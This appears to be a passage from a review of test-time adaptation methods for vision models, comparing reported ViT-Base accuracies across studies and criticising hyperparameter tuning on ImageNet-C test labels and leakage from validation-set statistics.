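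Networks with the same name can start from very different accuracies. Before adaptation, "ViT-Base" scores 29.9% in the ZeroSiam study, 39.8% in the COME study and 55.5% in the EVA-0 study. The name specifies an architecture, but not the trained weights or how the software scales the pixels, and either could produce such a gap. The EVA-0 study used weights trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. With images sorted by class, DeYO reaches 62.3% in the ZeroSiam study and 64.5% in the EVA-0 study, gains of 32.4 and 9.0 points. Comparing only the gains would make DeYO look more than three times as effective in the ZeroSiam study, even though the final accuracies are close.

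It is therefore safest to compare methods within one study, though even there the competing methods may have worse settings than the new one. Before comparing results across studies, a reader should check that the unadapted accuracy, number of images, reset rule and number of forward passes all match.

### Settings chosen on the test set

Published accuracies can also be too high because researchers used the test set's labels to choose settings. Zhang and colleagues chose several of CAZO's settings by comparing accuracies on ImageNet-C, which they also used for their main results. An operator without labels could easily choose a value that lowers accuracy by several points. When the disturbance is raised from 0.1 to 0.2, accuracy falls from 69.0% to 61.8%. Accuracy is 68.8% when CAZO gives the newest curvature measurement a weight of 0.9, 64.4% at 0.95 and 0.1% at 1.

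Other studies partly avoid this. Wang and Wang found that FOZO was most accurate with eight prompts but used three, arguing that an operator usually can't tune this number on unseen data. Chen and colleagues kept EVA-0's disturbance size at its default. However, the strength they used for EVA-0's pull towards the source weights was the one that did best on the same ImageNet-C images. It scored 45.6%, compared with 43.6% for a pull ten times as strong and 44.1% for one a tenth as strong.

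Source statistics can leak information too. Both Niu et al. and Wang and Wang computed theirs from ImageNet's validation images, and ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those same images. The model therefore adapted using statistics from clean versions of its test images, which a deployed device would not have. The effect is probably small, because means and standard deviations reveal little about any single image, but computing them from training images would avoid the problem.

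An operator can get a fair estimate of accuracy by splitting both the labelled images and the corruption types into two parts. They choose every setting on one part, for example with noise and blur, then fix the settings and measure accuracy once on the other images with weather and digital corruptions.
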